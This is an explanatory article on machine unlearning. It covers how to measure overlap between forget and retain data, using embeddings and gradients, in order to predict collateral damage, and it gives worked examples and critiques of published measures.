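# Measuring the overlap between forget and retain data to predict unlearning damage

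## What are forget data, retain data and unlearning damage?

Machine unlearning removes chosen data, or the knowledge a model gained from them, after the model has been trained. It is meant to leave everything else intact, but the model often performs worse on the data it should keep. A language model made to forget some biographies gets worse at questions about other people. An image classifier made to forget half its pictures of couches misclassifies more of the couches it was meant to keep. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure how much structure the data to remove and the data to keep share inside the trained model. If such a measurement predicted the harm, a developer could use it before unlearning to choose what to remove.

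### Reasons for removing knowledge

Privacy law is one reason for unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people demand deletion of their personal data, but a model trained on that data may still reproduce it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives two more reasons, copyright and physical danger. Models can recite passages from memorised books such as the Harry Potter novels, and an assistant that solves laboratory problems could help somebody build a biological weapon. *PREUNLEARN* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) adds offensive hacking skills, such as exploit development.

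An alternative to unlearning dangerous knowledge is to train the model to refuse requests for it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that attackers can get round refusals with adversarial prompts, whereas a model cannot reveal knowledge it lacks. They also concede that much scientific knowledge, especially in cybersecurity, is useful for defence as well as attack, so deleting it may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

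The clean way to make a model forget data is to retrain it without that data, but this is slow even for small models. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) reports that retraining a modest image classifier took about 1,559 seconds, while the fastest alternative tested took 1.8 seconds. Retraining a language model on trillions of tokens for every deletion request is impractical.

### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained reference

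*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem formally. A training algorithm turns a dataset $D$ into an original model. The forget set $S$ is the subset of $D$ chosen for deletion, and the retain set is the remainder, $R = D \setminus S$. An unlearning algorithm takes the original model and both sets and returns a new model. This new model should resemble the retrained reference, which is the model that the same training algorithm produces from $R$ alone.

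Training depends on random seeds, so "resemble" must mean that two distributions of models are close. Zhao and colleagues use a condition from differential privacy. For every measurable set $B$ of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in $B$ is at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times the probability that retraining does, plus $\delta$, and the same holds with unlearning and retraining swapped. Unlearning is exact when $\epsilon = \delta = 0$. The only known exact methods for neural networks retrain either the whole network or the separately trained parts that the deletion affects. All the faster methods are approximate, and nobody knows their $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ in general, so researchers judge them by experiment.

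Nobody can list everything a language model trained on web text should keep, so in practice the retain set is a sample of such text. Unlearning can also damage the model's performance on material in neither the forget set nor the retain set.

### The test beds

Much of the evidence on images comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small labelled photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Studies of text repeatedly use three collections.

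- TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question–answer pairs each. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them.
- WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security (3,668 questions in the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark*). A good method lowers accuracy on these questions and leaves accuracy on MMLU, a broad general exam, where it was.
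- WikiText-103 is a body of Wikipedia articles that language models have very probably met in training. Su and colleagues cut 100 forget sets of 50 passages each from it.

Only WMDP deals with dangerous material, and its questions cover only precursors to the most dangerous knowledge and topics close to it, because publishing a list of that knowledge would be hazardous.

### The common methods

Most of the experiments in this field use one of six methods.

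- Gradient ascent (NegGrad in some image papers) changes the weights so as to raise the model's loss on the forget set, which is ordinary training in reverse. The loss has no upper limit, so the updates keep their force after the model has forgotten, and Zhang and colleagues observed a "catastrophic collapse" into gibberish.
- Gradient difference, or GradDiff, adds a term for the data to keep. It minimises $-L(\text{forget}) + L(\text{retain})$, where $L$ is the average loss; image papers call a close equivalent NegGrad+.
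- Negative preference optimization (NPO) also lowers the probability of the forget text, but its loss has a floor, and its pull on an example fades once the model has forgotten that example. The loss is the average over the forget set of $\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + (\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{\beta}\right)$, where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the current and the original model give to the text, and it turns into gradient ascent as $\beta$ goes to zero.
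- Random relabelling gives the forget examples random labels and trains the model on those.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on internal activations. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, training pushes the activations on forget text towards a fixed random vector of chosen length and holds the activations on retain text near their original values.
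- UNDIAL, from Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, takes the original model's scores for the next word, subtracts a fixed amount from the score of the word to forget, and trains the model to reproduce the result. The target stays put throughout, so training has somewhere to settle.

RMU and GradDiff need retain data by design. Gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL can run on the forget set alone, though researchers often add a retain term to NPO.

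### Two standards of damage

To find out what unlearning has harmed, a researcher can compare the unlearned model with either the original model or the retrained reference, and the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions.

Dolgova and Stich deleted 50% or 90% of the couch pictures from CIFAR-100's training data. They then tested two models, the retrained reference and one unlearned by gradient ascent, on unseen couch pictures and on those left in the training data.

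| Couch pictures deleted | Tested on | Retrained reference | Gradient ascent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | unseen couches | 49.6% | 31.0% | 18.6 |
| 50% | retained couches | 99.7% | 66.6% | 33.1 |
| 90% | unseen couches | 17.8% | 16.0% | 1.8 |
| 90% | retained couches | 98.8% | 32.4% | 66.4 |

On unseen couches, the retrained reference scores 31.8 points lower at 90% deletion than at 50%. No unlearning algorithm is involved in that drop, which happens because the model has seen fewer couches. Both gradient ascent runs start from a model trained on the full data, and on unseen couches the 90% run falls 15 points further below that model than the 50% run does. The 90% run therefore did more harm when measured against the original model. Measured against retraining, it did almost no harm on these pictures, while the 50% run did a great deal. The 90% run was still not a success,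 because its gap to retraining on the retained couches is double that of the 50% run. Those pictures were still in the training data, and a retrained model would recognise nearly all of them.

So deleting data inherently involves some loss of performance on its close neighbours. Dolgova and Stich use "collateral forgetting" only for the loss beyond what retraining without the deleted data would cause.

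The choice of standard also depends on the reason for unlearning. Someone who requests deletion on privacy grounds wants the data's influence gone, and the retrained reference shows how a model behaves without that influence. A developer who removes knowledge of pathogens wants the model to keep its knowledge of ordinary biology, even if a model trained without the pathogen papers would have learned it less well. The original model is the more natural standard for that purpose.

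The choice of reference often depends on how much compute retraining takes. Retraining is feasible on CIFAR. On TOFU, it takes only a short fine-tuning run on the remaining authors, and because GPT-4 invented all of them, the model's earlier training should contain no information about the forgotten ones. The WMDP and WikiText experiments have no retrained reference, so their results show change from the original model. This limits what they can prove about overlap, because a measure that predicts such change may partly be predicting a loss that retraining would also have caused.

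### Yardsticks

The simplest measure is accuracy change, the percentage points gained or lost on a stated set of questions or images. Zhao and colleagues combine three accuracy differences in a score they call "tug-of-war". For each of the forget, retain and test sets, they subtract the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned model and the retrained reference from one, then multiply the three results. A perfect match scores 1. Gradient ascent in the 50% couch experiment would score about 0.76 (0.788 × 0.987 × 0.975). Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the forget set, where the model still recognised 68.6% of the deleted couches, against 47.4% for the reference. The 18.6-point loss on unseen couches barely lowers the score because the test set covers 100 classes and the average gap across them is only 2.5 points, so a model can score well despite severe damage to a small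 part of what it knows.

Researchers use perplexity for running text. It measures how badly a model predicts each next word, so lower is better. The perplexity ratio divides perplexity after unlearning by perplexity before, so 1 means no change and 2 means perplexity has doubled. The ratio can be computed on any passage without writing questions, but it only loosely tracks usable knowledge. Su and colleagues checked it against multiple-choice questions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after gradient ascent. Perplexity rose almost fivefold on the forget passages (a ratio of 4.97), and accuracy fell by 9.3 points. On passages about unrelated subjects, perplexity more than doubled (2.31), but accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. Both measures showed more damage on the forget passages, but a large ratio need not mean a large loss of answerable facts. The check covered only one model and one unlearning method.

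Neither figure means much without a measure of how much the model has forgotten, because a method that changes nothing does no damage. Forgetting is not enough by itself either, since a model that answers "I don't know" to everything has forgotten its target perfectly. Researchers therefore draw a trade-off curve, which plots forgetting against retention as they vary the strength or length of unlearning. Maini and colleagues plot "model utility", the harmonic mean of nine scores on material to keep, against "forget quality", the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference on the forget set. A high p-value means that the test does not detect a difference between the two models.

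Dong and colleagues drew such curves for GPT-Neo 125M, a small language model, and their results show that comparing methods at a single point can mislead. They measured forgetting by extraction likelihood, the degree to which the model still reproduces memorised passages, and retention by MAUVE, a measure of the quality of generated text. The original model had an extraction likelihood of 0.202 and a MAUVE score of 0.718. When extraction likelihood was cut by roughly half, the MAUVE score was 0.685 for NPO, 0.674 for UNDIAL and 0.119 for gradient ascent. With stronger settings, NPO's MAUVE score fell to 0.026 at an extraction likelihood of 0.038, while UNDIAL still scored 0.450 at an extraction likelihood of 0.019. A test of whether overlap predicts damage therefore has to hold the degree of forgetting steady, or the strength of the method will hide the effect of overlap.

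### The entanglement hypothesis

According to the entanglement hypothesis, if the forget and retain data share structure inside a model, a change aimed at one will also affect the other, and the more structure they share, the worse the damage. Zhao and colleagues give an example with random relabelling. Suppose a forget image and a retain image have nearly the same embedding, the vector of internal activations that the model assigns to an input. Training the model to confidently put the forget image in a wrong class will then tend to move the retain image into that class too.

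Researchers use the word "entanglement" for at least three things. Zhao and colleagues use it for overlap of representations, where the embeddings of the forget and retain sets occupy the same region. Others use it for coupling of gradients. The gradient of an example's loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that loss fastest. If a forget example and a retain example have similar gradients, a weight update that makes the model worse on one also makes it worse on the other. The word can also refer to links between facts, such as a person's birthplace and nationality, or between two encyclopedia articles that cite each other. Researchers can draw these links as a graph from the text alone.

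These properties need not occur together. Two invented authors in TOFU may share no facts, but their question–answer pairs come from the same prompt template, and a model may well give those pairs similar embeddings. Evidence that one kind of entanglement predicts damage therefore does not show that the others do.

Maini and colleagues use the phrase "knowledge entanglement" in yet another way. When they applied GradDiff to a model with 10 authors to forget, its answers deteriorated sharply for the other invented authors, less for real authors, and hardly at all for world facts. They took this ordering as a sign of entanglement. That inference is reasonable, but it relies on damage already done, and predicting damage requires a quantity that can be computed from the original model before unlearning.

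## How is overlap measured from a model's internal representations?

A researcher can measure overlap between representations before unlearning by running each forget and retain example through the original model and recording the activations at one layer, which gives one embedding per example. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) calls the two sets entangled when the distance between their embedding distributions is small. This definition doesn't specify which distance to use, and two reasonable choices can rank the same pairs of sets in opposite orders.

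Below, $\phi_i$ is the embedding of example $i$, and $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the mean embeddings (centroids) of the retain set $R$ and the forget set $S$.

### Centroid distance and cosine

The simplest measures compare only the clouds' centroids, using either the Euclidean distance between them, $\|\mu_S - \mu_R\|$, or the cosine of the angle between them, $\mu_S \cdot \mu_R / (\|\mu_S\|\,\|\mu_R\|)$. The cosine is 1 when the centroids point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Su and colleagues compute both measures, along with the ratio of the centroids' lengths. Cosine ignores length, so the centroids (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a cosine of 1 although they are 9 units apart.

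A cosine can also be high simply because all of a model's embeddings share a large common component, which pushes every cosine close to 1. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting the shared component leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. A raw cosine of 0.98 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the usual cosine between unrelated examples in the same model.

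Dolgova and Stich instead take the cosine between each retained example's embedding and the average forget embedding, $s(x) = \cos(\phi(x), \mu_S)$. Scoring each example lets them investigate which retained examples are at risk, which a single distance between centroids cannot show.

The average suits their forget sets because those consist of pictures of one kind of object. They note that it may blend separate neighbourhoods when the forget set is mixed. Suppose the forget set contains two unrelated examples with embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Their average points halfway between them. A retained example at (0.71, 0.71, 0), which is 45 degrees from both, gets the maximum score of 1, while a retained example at (1, 0, 0) scores only 0.71 even though it is identical to one of the forgotten examples.

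### Nearest neighbours and projections

Comparing individual examples avoids this problem. For a forget example $x$, the nearest-neighbour similarity is

$$s_{\text{NN}}(x) = \max_{x' \in R} \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x')).$$

Dolgova and Stich suggest a version of this for mixed forget sets that would collect the retained examples most similar to each forget example. They could also group the forget set into clusters and find the retained examples nearest each cluster's centre. Checking every pair takes more computation because the number of comparisons is the product of the two set sizes, though approximate search methods reduce that number.

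*RULER* (2026) lists each retain record's similarity to the closest other retain record, then ranks each forget record's nearest-neighbour similarity within that list. A rank of 0.5 means that the forget record is as close to its nearest retain record as a typical retain record is. Ranking avoids the shared-component problem because a large common component raises all the similarities in the list together. *RULER* computes these ranks on the unlearned model, where a rank above 0.5 is a sign that traces of the record remain. The same calculation on the original model would measure overlap before unlearning.

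Nearest-neighbour similarity depends on a single retained example, so one near-duplicate can determine it. Adding examples to the retain set can raise this similarity but never lower it. This matters particularly for language models, because the retain set is a small sample of what the model should keep, and the true nearest neighbour of a forgotten passage may well be outside that sample.

Dolgova and Stich's theoretical analysis leads to another measure that avoids averaging, the projection of a retained example onto the span of the forget set. The span contains every vector that can be built by scaling and adding forget embeddings. If the forget embeddings are the rows of a matrix $X_F$, the projection of an example $x$ is

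$$X_F^\top (X_F X_F^\top)^{-1} X_F\, x.$$

Its length divided by the length of $x$ ranges from 0 to 1. In the example above, both retained vectors score 1, and a retained vector at (0, 0, 1) scores 0. The formula works only if the forget embeddings are linearly independent. If the forget set has as many independent vectors as the embedding has dimensions, it spans the whole space and every retained example scores 1. The measure therefore suits small forget sets or embeddings with very many dimensions.

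### The entanglement score

Two centroids 4 units apart indicate clean separation if each cloud is 1 unit wide, and heavy overlap if each is 20 units wide. Zhao and colleagues therefore divide the spread within the sets by the distance between them. With $\mu$ as the mean embedding of all the training data, their entanglement score is

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\|\phi_i - \mu_R\|^2 + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}\|\phi_j - \mu_S\|^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\|\mu_R - \mu\|^2 + \|\mu_S - \mu\|^2\right)}.$$

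A higher score means more overlap. Multiplying every embedding by the same constant leaves the score unchanged, because the constant cancels.

For example, suppose each embedding is a single number, the retain set is {0, 2} and the forget set is {4, 6}. Their means are 1 and 5 and each has a variance of 1, so the numerator is 2. The overall mean is 3, which is 2 away from both means, so the denominator is ½(4 + 4) = 4 and the score is 0.5. If the forget set is instead {2, 4}, both sets contain 2. The forget set's mean is then 3 and the overall mean is 2. The numerator is still 2, but the denominator falls to ½(1 + 1) = 1, so the score rises to 2, reflecting the greater overlap.

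The score fails when the sets share a mean. If the retain set is {−1, 1} and the forget set is {−5, 5}, both means are 0, so the denominator is 0 and the score is infinite, indicating maximum overlap. Yet the nearest forget and retain points are 4 apart, twice as far as in the first example, and the rule "further than 3 from zero" separates the sets perfectly. Something similar can happen with real data, because a forget set with a few images from every class has a mean close to the overall mean, regardless of how close the retain images are to each forget image.

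The score can also understate overlap. If the retain set has nine points at 0 and one at 10, and the forget set has two points at 10, the score is 0.31. This is lower than for the cleanly separated sets in the first example, even though one retained point coincides with the forget set, because the nine distant points outweigh it.

The relative size of the sets matters too. Let $f$ be the forget set's share of the data and $D$ the distance between the two centroids. The overall mean is the weighted average $\mu = (1-f)\mu_R + f\mu_S$. It therefore lies $fD$ from the retain centroid and $(1-f)D$ from the forget centroid, and the denominator is

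$$\frac{D^2\left(f^2 + (1-f)^2\right)}{2}.$$

This equals $D^2/4$ when the sets are the same size and approaches $D^2/2$ as the forget set shrinks. If the spreads and centroids stay fixed, the score halves as $f$ falls from one half towards zero. Any difference in score between a forget set of 5% and one of 50% therefore partly reflects their sizes.

A further problem is that the score has no natural zero or maximum, so it is hard to say what counts as high. A random forget set provides a reference point. Its centroid differs from the retain centroid only by sampling error, and the expected squared distance is about $V/(nf(1-f))$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $V$ is their total variance. The numerator is about $2V$, so $V$ cancels and the score is roughly

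$$\frac{4nf(1-f)}{f^2 + (1-f)^2}.$$

Zhao and colleagues used forget sets of 3,000 images from a total of 45,000. For a random selection of that size, this formula gives a score of about 12,800. The forget sets they label highly entangled score 1,612 on CIFAR-10 and 3,877 on CIFAR-100, so by their own measure these sets are further from the rest of the data than a random selection would be. The labels low, medium and high apply only within their experiment.

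Zhao and colleagues also scored forget sets chosen by how strongly the model memorised each image, with scores from 14,737 to 58,683. They concluded that memorisation and entanglement are distinct properties. That may be right, but the comparison with random selection suggests a simpler explanation. The centroids of these sets are close to the overall mean, as they are for a random selection, and the score cannot show whether individual images have close neighbours in the retain set. The reference value also grows in proportion to $n$, so scores from datasets of different sizes are not comparable.

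### Maximum mean discrepancy and sliced Wasserstein distance

Other measures compare the full shape of the two clouds. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function that says how similar two points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel $k(x, y) = \exp(-\|x-y\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the bandwidth $\sigma$. Squared MMD is

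$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}(R, R) + \overline{k}(S, S) - 2\,\overline{k}(R, S),$$

where each $\overline{k}$ is the average similarity over all pairs drawn from the two sets named. If the sets come from the same distribution, points are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is near zero. A higher MMD means less overlap.

The Wasserstein distance measures the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. In one dimension, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two sets of equal size is the average squared gap after sorting both sets and pairing their values in order. For {0, 2} and {4, 6}, both gaps are 4, so the squared distance is 16. The Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate reliably in high dimensions, so researchers often use the sliced version, which projects both clouds onto many random directions, solves the one-dimensional problem on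 each, and averages the results.

The table applies these measures to the four pairs of sets above, with $\sigma = 1$ for MMD.

| Retain | Forget | Centroid distance | Nearest pair | Entanglement score | MMD² | Squared Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 2} | {4, 6} | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.07 | 16 |
| {0, 2} | {2, 4} | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 4 |
| {−1, 1} | {−5, 5} | 0 | 4 | infinite | 1.07 | 16 |
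| nine at 0, one at 10 | two at 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.31 | 1.62 | 90 |

MMD and the Wasserstein distance handle the shared mean correctly, since they treat {−1, 1} and {−5, 5} as no closer than the first pair. On the last row, they do no better than the entanglement score because they also describe whole sets. Only the nearest-pair distance reveals the retained point that overlaps the forget set.

MMD depends heavily on the bandwidth. If $\sigma$ is very large compared with the distances between points, MMD² is approximately $D^2/\sigma^2$, which depends only on the centroids, so MMD again fails to distinguish sets that share a mean. If $\sigma$ is very small, no two different points count as similar, and all pairs of sets look equally separate.

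The small-bandwidth problem may have affected Zhao and colleagues' use of MMD to check the entanglement score. On CIFAR-10 the two measures agreed. From the least to the most entangled forget set, the score rose from 310 to 1,612 and MMD fell from 0.052 to 0.028. On CIFAR-100 the score quadrupled, from 964 to 3,877, but MMD fell by less than 0.1%, from 0.018927 to 0.018914. If every image counted as similar only to itself, MMD for sets of 3,000 and 42,000 images would be $\sqrt{1/3{,}000 + 1/42{,}000} \approx 0.0189$. All three CIFAR-100 values lie within 0.2% of that figure. Assuming they are values of MMD and not of its square, the kernel was probably too narrow. If so, the CIFAR-100 check provides almost no evidence for or against the entanglement score.

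Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, guard against both problems by leaving out the comparison of each example with itself and summing five Gaussian kernels of different widths. They also compute the entanglement score and the sliced Wasserstein distance, using 512 fixed random projections for the distance. Because the three measures have different scales, they report only the logarithm of each value's ratio to its value in a baseline model. This also removes the effect of set size, provided that every model is tested on the same examples. The three measures moved in the same direction across the models they trained, but the experiment kept the data fixed, so the measures might not agree across different forget sets.

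Other studies have found that the choice of distance changes the conclusion. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025) compared the variance-based score with Wasserstein measures on image classifiers, and only the Wasserstein measures gave a clear comparison. *Unmerge* (2026) measured the distance between forget and retain embeddings after unlearning on CIFAR-100, and ranked unlearning methods by how close they came to the retrained reference. Its own method came first on the main distance, but in one setting SalUn, a relabelling method that updates only selected weights, came out ahead on a variant dominated by the shift between the two means. *Unmerge* also uses a retain sample of the same size as the forget set to keep set size from influencing the result.

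### Why centred kernel alignment does not measure overlap

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) often appears alongside these measures, but it answers a different question. *POUR* (2025) uses its linear form, which compares the embeddings that two models assign to the same $n$ inputs. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold these embeddings, one input per row, with the mean of each column subtracted. Then $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ are $n \times n$ tables of similarities between inputs, one table for each model, and

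$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2 \cdot \sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

CKA's numerator multiplies the two similarity tables cell by cell and adds up the products, so CKA is high when inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. Rotating or rescaling a model's embeddings does not change CKA, which makes it useful for comparing models.

The comparison makes sense only if corresponding rows of $X$ and $Y$ come from the same input. Forget and retain examples are different inputs with no natural pairing. The two sets also usually differ in size, and the formula can't be applied to sets of different sizes without subsampling the larger one.

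CKA is unaffected by the distance between the forget and retain sets, but it depends on the order of their rows. Suppose the retain embeddings are −1, 0, 1 and the forget embeddings are 99, 100, 101. The sets are nearly 100 units apart, but subtracting the means makes them identical, so CKA is 1. If the same forget embeddings are listed as 100, 99, 101, CKA falls to 0.25, even though neither set has changed.

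In *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) nonetheless use CKA between forget and retain representations as a sign of entanglement. They argue that unlearning works better after grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. They report CKA values of 0.459 and 0.129 and interpret the lower one as weaker entanglement. The difference may reflect a real change in how the network organises images, but it is not evidence that the forget and retain representations have moved apart. Liang and Li also support their wider argument by comparing gradients and measuring the results of unlearning directly.

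*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) uses CKA as intended, to compare models given the same inputs. It measures whether the unlearned model's representations are more similar to those of the retrained model or the original. The comparison requires an already unlearned model, so it cannot predict damage in advance.

### Layer, pooling and normalisation

All the measures use a set of vectors, and how a researcher obtains those vectors can change the result as much as the choice of formula can. The main studies obtained them in different ways.

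| Study | Model that supplies the vectors | Vector for each example | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | the image classifier to be unlearned | penultimate layer | entanglement score, MMD |
| Dolgova and Stich | the image classifier to be unlearned | penultimate layer, scaled to length 1 | cosine with the average forget vector |
| Wybitul and colleagues | the language model to be unlearned | final layer, averaged over tokens, scaled to length 1 | entanglement score, MMD, sliced Wasserstein |
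| Su and colleagues | a separate sentence encoder | 384 numbers per passage | centroid distance, cosine and length ratio |

A classifier's output layer computes the class directly from the penultimate layer's activations, so training pulls images of the same class together in that layer. A forget set made up of one whole class will look well separated from the retain data there, while a forget set of half the couch images will lie among the remaining couch images. An earlier layer, where activations respond more to colour and texture, could group the same images differently.

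It is less clear which layer to use for language models. Wybitul and colleagues measure overlap at the final layer of a 16-layer model, but RMU, one of the unlearning methods they test, redirects activations at layer 7 and updates weights in layers 5 to 7. We can't tell from the final-layer measurement whether biology and other subjects overlap more or less at layer 7, so it would make sense to also measure overlap where the method acts.

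Text also requires pooling, because a language model produces a vector for every token and the measures need one per passage. Wybitul and colleagues average over all non-padding positions. Their passages are 1,024 tokens long, so a 20-token sentence contributes only about 2% of the average. If the model must forget one hazardous step in a long and otherwise ordinary article, the pooled vector will mostly reflect the ordinary part. The average also includes any wording shared by all examples, such as TOFU's prompt template.

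Normalising vectors to length 1 removes the effect of their length on the measurement. The squared Euclidean distance between two normalised vectors is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so distance and cosine can be computed from each other and no two points are more than 2 apart. This makes it easier to choose a bandwidth for MMD, and Wybitul and colleagues use five, ranging from 0.41 to 1.64. Zhao and colleagues' formula doesn't normalise the vectors, so examples with long vectors contribute most to the spread.

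Dolgova and Stich scale each retained vector to length 1, but they add up the forget vectors at their original lengths and scale only the sum. Forget examples with longer vectors therefore have more influence on the average direction.

### The model's own vectors or a separate encoder's

Su and colleagues embed each text with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small public model, instead of using the target model's activations. The model turns sentences and short passages into vectors, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Su and colleagues describe the resulting features as "entirely model-agnostic" and treat the cosine between centroids as a proxy for topical overlap.

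An external encoder can't show how overlap differs between models, because its vectors depend only on the text. It gives two passages the same similarity whether the target model is Llama or Qwen, and whether or not the target has learned their content. Wybitul and colleagues trained six language models on the same Wikipedia articles and found that biology overlapped with other subjects to different degrees in each. An external encoder would have given all six models the same score.

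The distance between two texts' encoder embeddings measures how similar they are in topic. It may still predict damage if models tend to store related topics in related ways, and Su and colleagues test it for that purpose. Computing it requires no access to the target model's weights, and each text has to be encoded only once. But even if the distance predicts damage, that alone would not show that shared structure inside the model causes the damage.

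Su and colleagues used the same encoder to sort the Wikipedia passages into topics and to measure centroid distance. They clustered the encoder's vectors and discarded passages that fitted no cluster, so passages from different topics are far apart in its space by construction. Centroid distance separates same-topic from different-topic damage partly because the topics were defined this way, and a different encoder might separate the two less clearly.

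## How is overlap measured from gradients?

Unlearning is a series of changes to a model's weights, and gradients describe how such changes affect the loss on each example. A gradient-based measure of overlap therefore gives a direct prediction of damage.

### The first-order damage rule

Let $g_F$ and $g_R$ be the gradients of the average forget loss $L_F$ and the average retain loss $L_R$. One step of gradient ascent with step size $s$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + s\,g_F$. Over a short enough step a loss changes almost linearly, so the change in the retain loss is roughly its gradient multiplied by the movement of the weights:

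$$L_R(\theta + s\,g_F) - L_R(\theta) \approx s\; g_F \cdot g_R.$$

*Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language models. A positive inner product means that the forgetting step also raises the retain loss, and a value near zero means that the step barely affects that loss. The idea is older than its use in unlearning. *Stiffness* (2019), a study of how neural networks generalise, defines the same quantity in two equivalent ways, as the change in one example's loss after a tiny step on another and as the overlap of the two gradients.

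Suppose a model has two weights, the forget gradient is (3, 4), the retain gradient is (4, 3) and $s = 0.01$. The inner product is 24, so the retain loss rises by 0.24. If the retain gradient is (0.4, 0.3) instead, the inner product is 2.4 and the loss rises by 0.024. The cosine is 0.96 in both cases because it ignores the gradients' lengths. It therefore misses that the retain loss is ten times steeper in the first case, which makes the damage ten times larger.

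The length of the forget gradient also matters. The step above raises the forget loss by $s\,\|g_F\|^2 = 0.25$. If the forget gradient were (6, 8), its inner product with (4, 3) would double to 48, but a step size of 0.0025 would then raise the forget loss by the same 0.25 and the retain loss by only 0.12. To compare forget sets at an equal degree of forgetting, a researcher therefore needs the damage per unit of forgetting, $g_F \cdot g_R / \|g_F\|^2$, which is 0.96 for the forget gradient (3, 4) and 0.48 for (6, 8).

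The rule also works for other methods if $g_F$ is replaced with their own update. NPO's first step from the original model is the same as gradient ascent's, while RMU needs the gradient of its activation loss. GradDiff moves the weights along $g_F - g_R$. The table shows the change in loss after one step with the forget gradient (3, 4) and $s = 0.01$.

| Retain gradient | Cosine | Retain loss, gradient ascent | Retain loss, GradDiff | Forget loss, GradDiff |
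|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | +0.24 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 0.96 | +0.024 | +0.0215 | +0.226 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The retain gradients (4, 3) and (0.4, 0.3) have the same cosine with the forget gradient but lead to different outcomes. With (4, 3), GradDiff protects the retain data but hardly forgets anything. With (0.4, 0.3), it forgets almost as much as gradient ascent and does almost as much damage.

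### How much of the damage is avoidable?

Gradient ascent ignores the retain data, so it may do more damage than necessary. In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) find the smallest change in retain loss that a step of length at most $\rho$ can produce while raising the forget loss by at least $Q$. They prove that, for gradients of fixed length, this minimum change never falls as the inner product of the forget and retain gradients rises, and they use the inner product to measure hardness.

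The angle $\alpha$ between the gradients also has a clear meaning in this problem. When the inner product is positive, a step that does no first-order harm to the retain data exists as long as

$$Q \le \rho\,\|g_F\| \sin\alpha.$$

A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to a sine of 0.28. In the example with gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3), a step perpendicular to the retain gradient and as long as the gradient ascent step could therefore raise the forget loss by 0.07 instead of 0.25, while leaving the retain loss no higher. So even when the gradients are strongly aligned, a method that uses retain data may be able to forget without raising the retain loss, though more slowly.

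Chen and colleagues tested their measure on CIFAR-10 with forget sets that ranged from a whole class to a random mixture of all classes. Across five mixtures, the estimated inner product correlated with the mixing proportion at about 0.99. As the mixture became more like the retain data, all the methods they tested, including their own, achieved less forgetting or less improvement on the retain data. These results support the inner product as a measure of similarity, but five points along one constructed scale can't show that it predicts damage better than other measures.

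With the loss gradients used here, a positive inner product is harmful. Some papers reverse the sign by taking the gradient of the objective that unlearning minimises, which for gradient ascent is the negative of the forget loss. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) reports negative average cosines between the forget and retain tasks on WMDP for every method it compares, and interprets them as conflict. *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* (2025) likewise treats alignment between the two objectives as desirable.

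### The link to representations

A linear model shows how gradient overlap relates to the overlap of embeddings. Let the model's output be $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a fixed feature vector, and let the loss be half the squared residual $r$, the output minus the target. The gradient for one example is then $r\,\phi(x)$, and the inner product for a forget example and a retain example is

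$$g_F \cdot g_R = r_F\, r_R\; (\phi_F \cdot \phi_R).$$

If the feature vectors have a similarity of 0.9 and the residuals are 2 and 3, the inner product of the gradients is 5.4. If training has reduced both residuals to 0.01, the inner product is 0.00009, although the representations overlap exactly as much as before. The cosine of the two gradients does not depend on the size of the residuals. It equals the cosine of the feature vectors, with its sign flipped if the model overshoots one target and undershoots the other.

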